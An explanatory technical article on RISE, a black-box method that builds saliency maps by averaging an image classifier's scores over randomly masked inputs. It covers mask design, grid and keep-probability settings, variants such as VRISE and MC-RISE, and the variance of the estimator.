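# RISE and its descendants: saliency maps estimated from randomly masked inputs

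## What random masking measures

RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) explains a single output of a machine-learning model, most often the probability that an image classifier assigns to one kind of object. It blacks out random parts of the image, runs the classifier on what remains, and repeats this several thousand times with different parts missing. Regions that tend to be visible when the probability is high receive high values in the saliency map. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), at Boston University, proposed the method in *RISE* for classifiers whose inner workings can't be accessed, and published it at the British Machine Vision Conference. Gosselin and Schyns (2001) had already shown people random fragments of pictures in *Bubbles*, to find out which visual information they rely on in recognition tasks.

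The output is a saliency map, an array with one number per pixel representing how much that pixel matters to the score. The score is whatever single number the user wants explained, such as the probability a classifier gives to "goldfish".

People mostly want such maps when a model has done something odd. Petsiuk and colleagues start with a photograph of several sheep in which ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, had also detected a cow. The map for "cow" highlighted the one black sheep, while the classifier recognised only the white ones as sheep. They suspect that the training data held few black sheep. This is a guess, but a useful one, because somebody with the training data can check it and add more black sheep. In their second photograph, of two birds, the same classifier gave 100% to "bird" and 39% to "person", and most of the evidence for "person" lay on the left-hand bird.

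Both maps describe the classifier's response to the photograph, not the photograph itself. If a network recognises cars largely by the road underneath them, a correct map for "car" has to highlight the road, even if that looks wrong to a person.

### What a black-box method may use

The user of a black-box method can submit any input to the model and read the output. They have no access to the weights, the activations (the intermediate values a network computes between input and output), or the gradients (the rates at which the output changes as an input or an activation changes).

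Most saliency methods available in 2018 needed access to some of a network's internals. Grad-CAM, for example, weights the network's feature maps by the gradient of the score. LIME needed only inputs and outputs, because it fits a simple linear model to the scores of perturbed copies of the input. On images, though, the units it perturbs are usually superpixels, patches of similar neighbouring pixels that a separate algorithm cuts out beforehand, and Petsiuk and colleagues objected that these patches may not match the regions the classifier depends on. RISE needs neither internals nor superpixels. A more recent paper, *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* (2026), calls RISE the "simpler black-box route" and describes all perturbation methods as input-output experiments.

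RISE is a black-box method, which is convenient when a model sits behind somebody else's interface. It also serves as a control in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026), which compares explanation methods across different network designs. A method that uses a network's internals may do well on one design simply because it fits that design. If such a method does better than RISE, the advantage comes from that fit. If RISE does as well or better, using the internals has added nothing.

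### The expected score, given that the pixel is visible

Petsiuk and colleagues define the importance of a pixel as the expected score over random masks, given that the pixel is visible. In symbols:

S(λ) = E[ f(I ⊙ M) | M(λ) = 1 ]

Here, I is the image and λ is one of its pixels. M is a random mask, an array with a 1 for each visible pixel and a 0 for each hidden one. ⊙ is pixel-by-pixel multiplication, so I ⊙ M is the image with its hidden pixels set to black. f is the model, restricted to the one score being explained.

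E stands for expectation, the average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The vertical bar means "given that", which is called conditioning. Conditioning on a pixel being visible means discarding every mask that hides it and averaging the scores over the remaining masks. The result can be called the visible mean. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) sorts 26 explanation methods by how they remove parts of the input and how they summarise the consequences. It labels RISE's summary "mean when included", and RISE is the only method in its catalogue with that label.

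Intuitively, a masked image scores high when the mask preserves something important. A pixel on the sheep's head is visible in every mask that preserves the whole head, so its average includes all of those high scores. A pixel in a far corner of the field is visible in about as many masks, but those masks preserve the head no more often than other masks do.

Computing this average exactly is infeasible for a real image. RISE switches the cells of a coarse grid on and off instead of single pixels, but even the 7 by 7 grid that Petsiuk and colleagues used has 2 to the power of 49 possible masks, about 563 trillion, and each requires one run of the model. They therefore averaged over a random sample of masks, 4,000 for one network and 8,000 for another. The result is a Monte Carlo estimate, an average over random samples that approximates the average over all possibilities. As with an opinion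 poll, a second sample gives a somewhat different answer.

### A four-cell image, worked in full

With few enough cells one can do the whole calculation by hand. Take an image of four cells, a, b, c and d, and leave each one visible with probability 0.5, independently of the others. That makes 16 masks, all equally likely. Suppose the classifier behaves as follows:

- the score is 0.8 if a and b are both visible;
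- it is 0.2 if exactly one of them is visible;
- it is 0 if both are hidden.

Cells c and d have no effect at all. Each entry below is the score under one of the 16 masks.

| | c and d visible | only c visible | only d visible | c and d hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a and b visible** | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| **only a visible** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| **only b visible** | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
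| **a and b hidden** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Cell a is visible in the eight masks of the top two rows. Their scores add up to 4 × 0.8 + 4 × 0.2 = 4.0, and dividing by eight gives a visible mean of 0.5. Cell b is visible in the first and third rows, which also contain four scores of 0.8 and four of 0.2, so its visible mean is also 0.5.

Cell c is visible in the first two columns. Each column sums to 0.8 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0 = 1.2, so the eight scores sum to 2.4, and the mean score when c is visible is 0.3. Cell d is visible in the first and third columns, so its mean is also 0.3.

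The finished map is therefore 0.5, 0.5, 0.3, 0.3. The classifier ignores the last two cells, yet their values are more than half those of the first two, which alone determine its output.

Estimating the same averages from a random sample of masks introduces error. Suppose six random masks leave visible {a, b, d}, {c}, {a, c}, {b, c, d}, {a, b} and {d}, and the scores are 0.8, 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.8 and 0 respectively. Averaging for each cell over the three masks in which it is visible gives 0.6 for a, 0.6 for b, 0.13 for c and 0.33 for d. The two relevant cells still have the highest averages, but d now looks two and a half times as salient as c, although neither affects the score.

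### Why an irrelevant cell does not get zero

The value 0.3 is the average score over all 16 masks (4.8 divided by 16). Conditioning on c being visible discards half the masks, but a and b are visible in the same proportion of the remaining masks, so the average doesn't change. Any cell that has no influence on the score gets this average. If the score is a probability, which cannot be negative, the average is zero only when the score is zero under every mask.

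Theorists often require an explanation method to assign zero to a feature that has no effect. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), lists this property as conditional for RISE but doesn't state the condition. For the visible mean defined above, the condition is the one just given, and hardly any real classifier meets it.

One can see the same thing in a formula when the model is linear, meaning that its score is a constant b plus a weighted sum of the inputs, with weight w for each input x. If p is the probability that an input stays visible, the visible mean of input i works out as

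(1 − p) · wᵢxᵢ + (b + p · Σⱼ wⱼxⱼ)

The first term is the input's contribution, scaled down by a factor. The bracket is the average score over all masks, which is the same for every input. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports the general form of this result, that RISE agrees with "gradient times input" for a linear model, up to a multiplicative and an additive constant.

So only the differences between values within one map are meaningful. A value of 0.3 marks an irrelevant cell in the four-cell image, but it would mark a very important region in the map of a classifier whose average score is 0.05. If the classifier's score were 0.1 higher under every mask, every value in the map would rise by 0.1, but the explanation would stay the same. Heat maps tend to hide this offset because plotting software commonly stretches the colours from the map's lowest value to its highest, which makes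 the lowest value look like zero.

A cell whose presence lowers the score, such as a patch of water that counts against "sheep", has a visible mean below the average of all the recorded scores. The coldest region in a stretched heat map could be neutral background or evidence against the class. Comparing its visible mean with that average distinguishes the two and requires no further model runs.

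### What else goes into the number

The visible mean depends on the masks as well as on the model. If each cell in the four-cell example stays visible with probability 0.75 instead of 0.5, the relevant cells get 0.65 and the irrelevant ones 0.525. The gap between them shrinks from 0.2 to 0.125, although the image and classifier are the same. Sarpong and Commey make the general point that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." In their scheme, the distribution of the perturbations is the choice that defines RISE.

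The map therefore also describes the classifier's behaviour on heavily damaged images. With 49 cells and p = 0.5, about half of the image is typically missing, and the chance of drawing a mask that hides nothing is one in 563 trillion. In practice, the average never includes the score of the intact image, which is presumably the one the user cares about. Whether this matters depends on how sensibly the classifier responds to images full of black patches. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for tissue images, raises the concern that random masking patterns may not correspond to any realistic region of tissue.

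RISE also loses information by reducing 16 scores to four numbers. Suppose a second classifier gives a score of 1.0 when a and b are both visible, 0 when exactly one of them is, and 0.2 when neither is. Unlike the first classifier, it gives a lower score when only a is visible than when nothing is. Yet the visible mean of a is (1.0 + 0) / 2 = 0.5, that of c is (1.0 + 0 + 0 + 0.2) / 4 = 0.3, and the map is identical to the earlier one. A RISE map can therefore show that a and b matter, but not that they matter together. *A Good Initialization is All You Need for Faithful Visual Attribution* describes this reduction to one score per region as the remaining weakness of perturbation methods in general.

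### The method in order

1. **Make the masks.** Switch each cell of a coarse grid on with probability p and off otherwise, then enlarge the grid to the size of the image, with soft edges and a small random shift. Repeat a few thousand times. After the enlargement a pixel can be partly visible, so mask values range from 0 to 1.
2. **Run the model.** Multiply the image by each mask, feed the result to the model and record the score. Each mask costs one model call, meaning one run of the model on one input, and these calls account for nearly all of the computing time. No call depends on the result of another, so they can run in parallel.
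3. **Average.** For every pixel, average the recorded scores, giving each score a weight equal to the pixel's visibility in that mask. In practice this amounts to adding up the masks, each multiplied by its score, and rescaling the sum. A classifier that outputs the probabilities of all its classes at once needs no further runs for a second map: the calls behind the map for "cow" also supply the scores for "sheep".

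## How the masks are made

A RISE mask begins as a grid of 7 by 7 cells and ends as an array of 224 by 224 numbers, one for each pixel of the photograph. Petsiuk and colleagues get from one to the other in three steps:

1. Set each cell to 1 (visible) with probability p and to 0 (hidden) otherwise, independently of the other cells. They used p = 0.5 throughout.
2. Enlarge the grid to 256 by 256 pixels with bilinear interpolation, which fills the space between the centres of two neighbouring cells with a gradual ramp from one value to the other.
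3. Cut out a window of 224 by 224 pixels, starting at a random distance of 0 to 32 pixels from the top edge and at another random distance, in the same range, from the left edge.

As a general rule, the enlarged grid's side is one cell size longer than the image's. The cell size is the image's side divided by the grid's side, here 32 pixels, so the enlarged grid is 256 pixels a side and the window has 32 pixels of room to move. The 7 cells stretched over 256 pixels are actually about 36.6 pixels each, so the window covers just over 6 cells a side.

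In the enlarged mask, a pixel at the centre of a visible cell has the value 1. A pixel halfway between the centres of a visible cell and a hidden one has the value 0.5, so multiplying the image by the mask halves the intensity of the image pixel there.

### Cells instead of pixels

Petsiuk and colleagues give two reasons not to use the simpler method of masking each pixel independently at random. First, slight changes in pixel values can greatly change a neural network's score, a weakness that adversarial attacks exploit, so a map built from pixel noise might mostly reflect the network's reaction to noise. Second, there would be too many possible masks. An image of 224 by 224 pixels allows 2 to the power of 50,176 of them, a number with more than 15,000 digits, and a larger space needs more samples for a good estimate.

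Pixel noise probably also hides very little. Sakowicz (2022), in *Detailed saliency maps generation using model-agnostic methods*, a master's thesis from Gdańsk University of Technology, argues that a classifier can fill in one-pixel gaps from their surroundings, so practically the whole picture stays usable even with half the pixels missing. Masks therefore need to hide regions large enough to affect the classifier's output.

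### What the enlargement and the shift do

Soft edges keep the masks from adding shapes that a classifier can respond to, as hard-edged holes would. Petsiuk and colleagues give the example of an oval patch of image on a blank canvas, which a classifier may well take for a balloon. Soft edges also make the finished map smooth, because the map is a weighted sum of the masks.

The random shift moves the cell borders from mask to mask. Without it, the borders would fall on the same pixels every time, and the grid would show up in the saliency map. Sakowicz shows maps made without the shift where the grid lines are still visible, even though the masks had soft edges.

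One implementation of RISE for object detectors, Vision Explanation Methods' *Source code for vision_explanation_methods.explanations.drise*, departs from this recipe. It uses nearest-neighbour interpolation to enlarge the grid, which gives hard-edged blocks. The code includes the comment "Interpolation mode makes a BIG difference for occlusion maps".

### Grid fineness

Petsiuk and colleagues don't explain why they chose 7 cells a side, and defaults vary between implementations. Facebook Research's *Source code for torchray.attribution.rise* copies the paper's ResNet50 settings of 7 cells a side, p = 0.5 and 8,000 masks. MindSpore, a machine-learning framework, uses 10 cells a side and 6,000 masks. XAITK, a toolkit for saliency maps, lets the user choose the number of cells and gives 8 a side as its example.

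Sakowicz tested the settings more systematically. His widest search covered 2,352 combinations, for RISE and for a variant of his own, but used only two photographs. A later comparison with more images made him doubt that the two were representative. He also tested fewer combinations on 200 images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, with ResNet50 as the classifier and 4,000 masks per map. The table gives the results for plain RISE. The deletion and insertion scores are areas under the curve of the classifier's score as pixels are removed or restored in order of saliency. The pointing game measures how often the map's peak falls inside a human-drawn box.

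| Grid | Deletion, p = 0.25 (lower is better) | Deletion, p = 0.5 | Insertion, p = 0.25 (higher is better) | Insertion, p = 0.5 | Pointing game, p = 0.25 | Pointing game, p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 0.112 | 0.126 | 0.630 | 0.628 | 77% | 71% |
| 5 × 5 | 0.101 | 0.110 | 0.641 | 0.643 | 84% | 79% |
| 7 × 7 | 0.094 | 0.099 | 0.648 | 0.658 | 89% | 85% |
| 9 × 9 | 0.090 | 0.093 | 0.646 | 0.661 | 90% | 86% |

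Finer grids did better in almost every case, though the gains were small beyond 7 by 7. They also made the results less stable. At p = 0.25, the standard deviation of the insertion score between independent runs rose from 0.010 on the coarsest grid to 0.022 on the finest. Sakowicz reports that maps made with more than about 12 cells a side are noisy unless one uses more than 10,000 masks.

This is partly because masks on a fine grid seldom leave a whole object visible. If an object covers four cells and p = 0.5, one mask in 16 leaves all four visible. On a grid twice as fine, the same object covers 16 cells, and only one mask in 65,536 leaves them all visible. Nearly every recorded score then comes from a mask that shows only fragments of the object.

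Brunke, Agrawal and George (2021), in *Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison*, also varied the grid, from 3 to 7 cells a side. In their two example photographs, finer grids gave separate peaks on individual animals where coarser grids gave a single blob. As the grid became finer, independent runs agreed less for the photograph of Yorkshire terriers but more for the photograph of pugs. They found no relation between the best grid and the size of the object.

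### Keep probability

Sakowicz recommends keeping between 20% and 50% of the cells visible. The paper's value of 0.5 is at the top of that range. In the table above, p = 0.25 gives better deletion and pointing scores than p = 0.5 on every grid, but p = 0.5 gives better insertion scores on grids with 5 or more cells a side.

When p is high, the averages of relevant and irrelevant cells move closer together, as they did in the four-cell example. Sakowicz calls this saliency misattribution. When p is very low, maps converge slowly, repeated runs produce different maps, and insertion scores get worse.

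The right value of p also depends on the picture. Brunke and colleagues found that three independent runs of RISE on a photograph of several goldfish still gave different maps after 32,768 masks each at p = 0.5. At p = 0.1 the maps agreed. Their explanation is that when half the image is visible, at least one goldfish almost always is too, so the classifier gives "goldfish" a high probability for nearly every mask. Arithmetic supports this. If there are five fish and each fills one cell, at least one is visible in 97% of masks at p = 0.5, but in only 41% at p = 0.1. Scores that hardly vary can't show which cells matter, so it makes sense to lower p for pictures with many copies of the same object.

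### Softmax competition

A high keep probability has a stranger effect on classifiers that end in the usual softmax layer, which turns the network's raw outputs into probabilities that add up to one. Evidence for one class therefore lowers the probability of the others.

Sakowicz came across this with a photograph of a bull mastiff, a large short-faced dog. At high p, the map had a deep trough over the dog's eyes and snout, making them the least salient part of the picture. The trough was absent at low p. The eyes and snout help identify the dog as a bull mastiff, but he found that they were also evidence for other candidate classes, Shih-Tzu and pug.

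Some invented numbers show how a feature can change sign like this. Suppose the photograph has two parts, body and snout, and the classifier knows 1,000 classes. The body adds 10 to the raw output for "bull mastiff" and 8 to the one for "pug". The snout adds 5 and 6. All other raw outputs are 0. Softmax then gives "bull mastiff" these probabilities:

| | Snout visible | Snout hidden |
|---|---|---|
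| **Body visible** | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| **Body hidden** | 0.10 | 0.001 |

When the body is visible, showing the snout lowers the score by 0.12 because it makes "pug" a plausible label again. When the body is hidden, showing the snout raises the score by about 0.09. RISE averages over both situations, and p sets the weight of each. At p = 0.25 the body is usually hidden, and the snout has a net effect of +0.04. At p = 0.75 the net effect is −0.06, so the snout turns cold on the saliency map.

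The two maps measure slightly different things, and neither is wrong. One shows what suggests a bull mastiff to the classifier at all, and the other shows what distinguishes a bull mastiff from a pug once most of the dog is visible. The cold patch therefore doesn't mean that the classifier ignores the face. Sakowicz inferred the role of softmax from the competing classes. He suggested repeating the test on a network without its softmax layer, which would settle the matter, but he didn't run it.

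### Blur

In RISE, the width of the soft edges depends on the cell size, so a finer grid also has sharper edges. The table of grid sizes therefore mixes the effects of grid size and edge sharpness. Sakowicz's variant of RISE happens to separate them. It draws its masks at full resolution, without the enlargement that softens edges in RISE, so he softened them with a Gaussian blur of adjustable strength.

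He found that too little and too much blur both hurt, and that a blur somewhat weaker than the one RISE produces on a grid of the same fineness worked best. To his surprise, blur mattered more than the change in cell shape, the subject of his thesis. These results come from the search on two photographs, however, and he never tried an adjustable blur on RISE's own square cells. That experiment is worth doing, since it would take little work and might improve RISE with no other change.

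Too much blur is harmful, probably because the classifier can still use dimmed pixels. In a side experiment, Sakowicz evenly darkened 50 random ImageNet photographs. For 90% of them, 40% of the original brightness was enough for the classifier to rank the correct class first. Large parts of a blurred mask preserve more brightness than that, so a mask with p = 0.5 and wide soft edges shows the classifier much more than half of the picture. In his search, strong blur worked best with a low p and weak blur with a high p.

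### Fill value

Something has to take the place of the hidden pixels. With an image X, a mask M and a fill image A, the classifier receives

M ⊙ X + (1 − M) ⊙ A

so that a pixel with mask value 0.5 becomes an even mixture of the photograph and the fill. On paper RISE uses black, since it multiplies hidden pixels by zero. In practice Petsiuk and colleagues multiply after preprocessing, when the software has already subtracted the average colour of the training images. Zero then stands for that average, and the hidden regions are a dull grey.

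Brunke and colleagues tested whether the choice of fill matters by comparing five fills on ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50: black, mid-grey, white, the original paper's fill of zero after preprocessing, and a heavily blurred copy of the photograph. Each map used 16,384 masks. They kept only photographs for which independent runs agreed closely, so random sampling can't account for the differences they saw.

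In the examples Brunke and colleagues show, changing the fill made a large difference to the map. With one fill, the map of a bird highlighted its left wing, and with another, its feet. In a photograph of a group, the fill affected how many of the people the map marked. Brunke and colleagues conclude that the available perturbation methods should not be used in practice. That goes further than their evidence on this point, which is four photographs with two fills each and no count of how often a new fill changes a map materially. But the four cases are clear enough to establish that a RISE map describes the photograph in comparison with a particular fill, so anyone who publishes a map should state which fill they used.

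Finding a neutral fill can be difficult. The usual test is whether the classifier, given only the fill image, assigns almost no probability to the class in question. Lightly blurred copies of the picture fail this test. Earlier studies had used Gaussian blurs with a standard deviation of 3 or 5, but Brunke and colleagues found that such copies can still score far above zero, so they used 10. A fill that passes the test can still cause problems where it meets the picture. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* warns that black or single-colour patches on tissue images create artefacts that distort the map.

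### Sliced objects

Even with sensible settings, a cell border can cut through an important feature. Sakowicz calls this feature slicing and demonstrates it on a photograph of several goldfish. He first placed the cells by hand so that each fish had its own, and the map clearly showed which fish the classifier recognised best. He then added a cell whose border cut that fish in two, and the fish that had ranked second now looked the most salient. When he cut that one as well, the whole map dimmed, and part of the first fish was again the most salient.

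Every run used the same photograph and classifier, with p = 0.125. At that setting, a fish in one cell is completely visible in one mask out of eight, while a fish split over two cells is completely visible in one out of 64. Suppose a whole fish scores 0.9 and half a fish 0.2, and ignore the rest of the picture. The fish in one cell then averages 0.9 over the masks that show it. Each half of the split fish averages 0.125 × 0.9 + 0.875 × 0.2, or about 0.29, because seven out of eight masks that show one half hide the other.

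The demonstration used a single fixed layout of cells, which is the worst case. RISE randomly shifts the cell borders, so the same fish is split in some masks and whole in others. This reduces the effect but can't remove it, because an object larger than a cell is always split. Raising p also helps because the pieces appear together more often, but it increases misattribution.

### Masks that hide everything

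Some masks are useless. If every cell happens to be off, the classifier sees only the fill, and if every cell is on, it sees the untouched photograph. Neither says anything about where the important regions are, and each costs a full model call. The probability of drawing one or the other, with n cells, is

pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ

The probability that a mask hides every cell or shows every cell is negligible for the paper's 49 cells and p = 0.5. It is nearly 12% for 16 cells and p = 0.125, and 39% for 9 cells and p = 0.1, almost all of it from masks that hide everything.

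The remedy is to check each grid and redraw the useless ones. Sakowicz's version checks only when the formula gives a probability above a limit set by the user, since on fine grids the check takes time and finds nothing. With 16 cells and p = 0.125, maps made this way converged somewhat faster than plain RISE maps, though the advantage fades as the number of masks grows. Throwing out the empty grids also raises the average share of the picture that is visible, so on a very coarse grid with a very low p, the actual p is noticeably higher than the one requested.

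### Irregular cells: VRISE

Sakowicz's main proposal, VRISE, replaces the squares with Voronoi cells. It scatters random points over the image, and each point's cell is the area closer to it than to any other point. The cells are polygons of varying shape and size. VRISE prepares many layouts, generates each mask from one of them, blurs it, and checks that it doesn't hide or show the whole image. It doesn't shift the masks randomly, because changing the layout has the same effect. VRISE needs about 100 layouts to match RISE, and Sakowicz recommends 500.

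In his largest experiment, he ran both methods three times on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, with the paper's settings, 1,000 layouts for VRISE and equal blur for both. This took 3.6 billion model calls.

| | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **ResNet50, RISE** | 0.0988 | 0.6582 | 87.3% |
| **ResNet50, VRISE** | 0.0917 | 0.6659 | 86.0% |
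| **VGG16, RISE** | 0.0880 | 0.5971 | 86.0% |
| **VGG16, VRISE** | 0.0807 | 0.6043 | 84.5% |

VRISE improved on RISE by 7 to 8% in deletion and about 1% in insertion, but did a little over one percentage point worse in the pointing game. These differences are small but probably real, since the pattern is the same for both classifiers. Sakowicz's RISE runs scored 0.658 on insertion with ResNet50, where Petsiuk and colleagues had reported 0.727, and he couldn't find the cause. His comparison of RISE and VRISE should still hold, since both went through the same code, but his figures can't be compared with those in the original paper.

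Irregular cells help most when the cells are large. In the test on 200 images, with 16 cells and p = 0.25, VRISE hit the object in 81% of pointing games and RISE in 77%. With 81 cells, RISE was ahead, by 90% to 87%. A user who can run a fine grid and thousands of masks has little reason to switch to VRISE, especially as its masks take longer to produce.

### Colour masks: MC-RISE

The dependence on the fill value is a problem for RISE, but it can also provide information. In *Visualizing Color-wise Saliency of Black-Box Image Classification Models*, Hatakeyama, Sakuma and colleagues (2020) proposed MC-RISE (Multi-Color RISE), which masks cells with several colours and produces a separate map for each. They had road signs in mind, where red and blue mean different things.

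The method covers each cell at random, with probability 0.5 in the experiments, and gives each covered cell one of five equally likely colours: red, green, blue, white or black. It then enlarges and randomly shifts the masks as in RISE. The map for red gives, at each pixel, the average score over masks that paint the pixel red minus the average score over masks that leave it uncovered. A negative value means that painting the spot red lowers the classifier's confidence.

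If a pixel is strongly negative for all five colours, the classifier presumably relies on the texture or shape at that point, and the colour hardly matters. If it is negative for some colours and near zero for one, the near-zero colour probably affects the classifier in much the same way as what is already there. A positive value for a single colour suggests that the colour is missing at that point and would raise the classifier's score.

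Hatakeyama and colleagues give an example of the last case. A classifier mistook a "priority road" sign for "no vehicles". The map for "priority road" was strongly positive for red at the centre of the sign, and the map for "no vehicles" was negative there for every colour except white. They suspect that overexposure had turned the centre white in the photograph. An ordinary RISE map could have shown that the centre mattered, but not what was wrong with it.

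The altered deletion score used to evaluate MC-RISE removes each pixel by painting it in the colour marked in the map as most damaging. With ResNet50 on a collection of traffic signs, MC-RISE scored 0.020, RISE 0.063 and LIME 0.129, where lower is better. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, at 0.098 for MC-RISE, 0.105 for RISE and 0.115 for LIME, which is consistent with colour mattering less for general photographs. The score favours MC-RISE by design because the other two methods produce no colour information for it to use. The results therefore show that the colour maps contain something useful, but not that MC-RISE is better at finding the important places.

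The extra detail leaves fewer masks for each average. With five colours and half the cells covered, a given pixel is red in only a tenth of the masks, or about 800 of the 8,000 that Hatakeyama and colleagues used. In RISE, with the same number of masks and p = 0.5, each pixel's average is taken over about 4,000 masks.

### Segments and tokens

Masks can also follow the contents of the picture. MFPP (Morphological Fragmental Perturbation Pyramid) divides the image into superpixels, as LIME does, but at several scales. It then hides random sets of superpixels, whereas RISE hides random squares. Superpixel borders tend to follow the outlines of objects, so the masks should cut through objects less often. The drawback, as with LIME, is that the map depends on the program that divides the image. Hatakeyama and colleagues cite evidence that LIME's explanations change with the way the image is divided.

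Vision transformers make it possible to remove a masked region instead of filling it in. These networks cut an image into small square patches and turn each into a token, a list of numbers that also encodes the patch's position. They can process a sequence of any length, so a patch's token can be left out. There is then no need to choose between black, grey and blur to fill the missing region. Transformer Input Sampling is built on this idea.

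Leaving tokens out has drawbacks too. The user needs access to the network after it has divided the image into patches, which an interface that accepts only images doesn't offer. Transformer Input Sampling also uses the network's activations to decide which tokens to keep, so it isn't a black-box method in the sense that RISE is. The borders of the hidden regions have to follow the patch borders, so the masks can't have soft edges or be shifted randomly by a few pixels. An image with half its tokens missing may also be unlike the images the network was trained on, even though it contains no grey squares.

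## From scores to a map, and the error of the average

Once the classifier has scored every masked image, RISE combines N masks and N scores into a map. Petsiuk and colleagues derive the rule for doing so from the definition of the visible mean. That definition is a sum over all possible masks m, in which each score counts in proportion to the probability of drawing m, given that pixel λ is visible:

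S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) · P[M = m | M(λ) = 1]

A conditional probability is the probability of both events together, divided by the probability of the condition. The probability of drawing m and also finding λ visible is P[M = m] if m leaves λ visible, and zero otherwise. Since m(λ) is 1 in the first case and 0 in the second, one can write both cases as m(λ) · P[M = m]. This gives

S(λ) = Σ f(I ⊙ m) · m(λ) · P[M = m] / P[M(λ) = 1]

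The numerator is the average of score times mask value over all masks. The denominator is the average mask value at λ, which is p. RISE replaces the average over all masks with an average over the N masks it has drawn. With fᵢ for the score under the i-th mask, Mᵢ, the published formula is

S(λ) ≈ [f₁M₁(λ) + f₂M₂(λ) + … + f_N M_N(λ)] / (N · p)

The denominator contains the expected mean of the masks, not the mean of the masks that RISE drew. This has a surprisingly large effect on the noise in the map.

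Petsiuk and colleagues give the formula but do not analyze its error. The error can be derived with elementary probability, and the unattributed calculations below are such derivations, not published results about RISE.

### Partly visible pixels

The derivation assumes that a pixel is either visible or hidden, but enlarging the grid produces mask values in between. Covert and colleagues point out that the formula gives the mean score with the pixel included only if one ignores the enlargement. With fractional masks, it gives a weighted mean, in which a mask that leaves the pixel 30% visible counts 30% as much as one that leaves it fully visible.

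The two can differ noticeably. In the four-cell example, cell a matters to the classifier and has a visible mean of 0.5, while the irrelevant cell c has 0.3. Suppose a pixel lies halfway between their centres and the scores are the same as before. The pixel is fully visible only when both cells are on, and the average score over those masks is 0.5. The published formula gives 0.4, halfway between the values for the two cells.

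This is because a pixel's mask value is a fixed weighted average of the on-off values of the cells around it for any one position of the grid, so the formula returns the same weighted average of those cells' visible means. The map for that position is therefore an enlarged, smoothed version of the cell values, and randomly shifting the grid averages many such versions. The average mask value at every pixel remains p because the weights add up to one.

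The weighted mean also uses more of the model calls. At p = 0.5, a pixel where four cells meet is fully visible in only one mask out of 16, so a strict conditional mean would discard the other 15. The weighted mean discards only the one in 16 that hides the pixel completely.

### The variance of the estimate

At the centre of a cell, a pixel's mask value is always 0 or 1. Let S be the mean and v the variance of the score over the masks that leave that pixel visible.

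Each mask contributes f · M/p to the average. This quantity has mean S. Its square is f²/p² in the fraction p of masks that leave the pixel visible, and zero in the others. Among the masks that leave it visible, f² averages v + S², so the mean square is (v + S²)/p. Subtracting the square of the mean gives the variance for one mask, and averaging over N independent masks divides it by N:

variance of the published formula = [v/p + S²(1 − p)/p] / N

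The first term is expected, since the average of more variable scores has a larger error. The second term doesn't depend on v, so it remains even if the classifier returns the same score for every mask.

The error comes from chance differences in how often each pixel is visible. Suppose a classifier scores every input 0.9, and a user draws six masks at p = 0.5. The formula divides each pixel's sum by 6 × 0.5 = 3. A pixel that is visible four times gets 4 × 0.9/3 = 1.2, and one that is visible twice gets 0.6. The map has a hot spot and a cold spot even though the classifier gives every input the same score, and 1.2 is too high to be an average probability.

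These differences shrink with thousands of masks but don't disappear. Over 4,000 masks at p = 0.5, a cell is visible 2,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of about 32. If every masked image scored 0.9, this variation alone would give the map values a standard deviation of about 0.014.

### Dividing by the actual count

The remedy is to divide each pixel's sum by the number of masks in which that pixel was visible. The constant classifier then gets exactly 0.9 everywhere. In general, the estimate becomes an ordinary average of about pN scores, so its variance is about v/(pN), without the S² term.

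The next table compares the two versions at p = 0.5 for two pixels. The last two rows give the typical error (the square root of the variance) with 4,000 masks.

| | Visible mean 0.3, standard deviation of scores 0.2 | Visible mean 0.9, standard deviation of scores 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Variance, dividing by pN** | 0.17/N | 0.83/N |
| **Variance, dividing by the actual count** | 0.08/N | 0.02/N |
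| **Typical error, dividing by pN** | 0.0065 | 0.0144 |
| **Typical error, dividing by the actual count** | 0.0045 | 0.0022 |

To reach the same accuracy, the published formula needs about twice as many masks for the first pixel and more than 40 times as many for the second. The effect is largest for confident classifiers, because the extra term grows with the square of the score. It also affects pictures with many copies of an object, such as the goldfish photograph in the tests by Brunke and colleagues. The scores of such pictures are nearly constant, which is difficult for any version of RISE, and the published formula adds to the difficulty.

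Dividing by the count requires no extra model calls. The program keeps a running sum of the masks and a running sum of the masks times their scores, and divides the second by the first at the end. The procedure is the same for fractional masks. The division matters even more when a program reuses one set of masks for many images, because without it every map contains the same spurious pattern, scaled by how high that image's scores are.

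Survey statisticians have known both versions for decades. The Horvitz–Thompson estimator divides by the expected total weight, and the Hájek estimator divides by the actual total. *Adaptive normalization for IPW estimation* (2021) identifies the first with plain importance sampling in the Monte Carlo literature and the second with self-normalised importance sampling. The Hájek estimator often has lower variance because its numerator and denominator rise and fall together. If a pixel is visible unusually often, its sum of scores and its count are both too large, and the errors largely cancel.

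*Optimal Control Variates for Survey Sampling and Causal Inference* (2026) notes that dividing by the actual total doesn't always reduce noise. For RISE, the exceptions occur only with fractional masks. For example, at p = 0.5, the value of a pixel halfway between two cells becomes noisier only if the average score with only one of the cells on is more than three times the average with both on. The pixel would have to lie on something that strongly suppresses the class, so dividing by the actual total is better for the great majority of pixels.

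### The visible mean and the visible-minus-hidden difference

Write H for the average score over the masks that hide a pixel. The overall mean score is a mixture of the two averages, p · S + (1 − p) · H. Rearranging gives

S = overall mean score + (1 − p) · (S − H)

The bracket is the visible mean minus the hidden mean. In the four-cell example at p = 0.5, cell a has a visible mean of 0.5 and a hidden mean of 0.1, so the formula gives 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.5, which matches the visible mean. For the irrelevant cell c, the difference is zero, so the formula gives the overall mean of 0.3.

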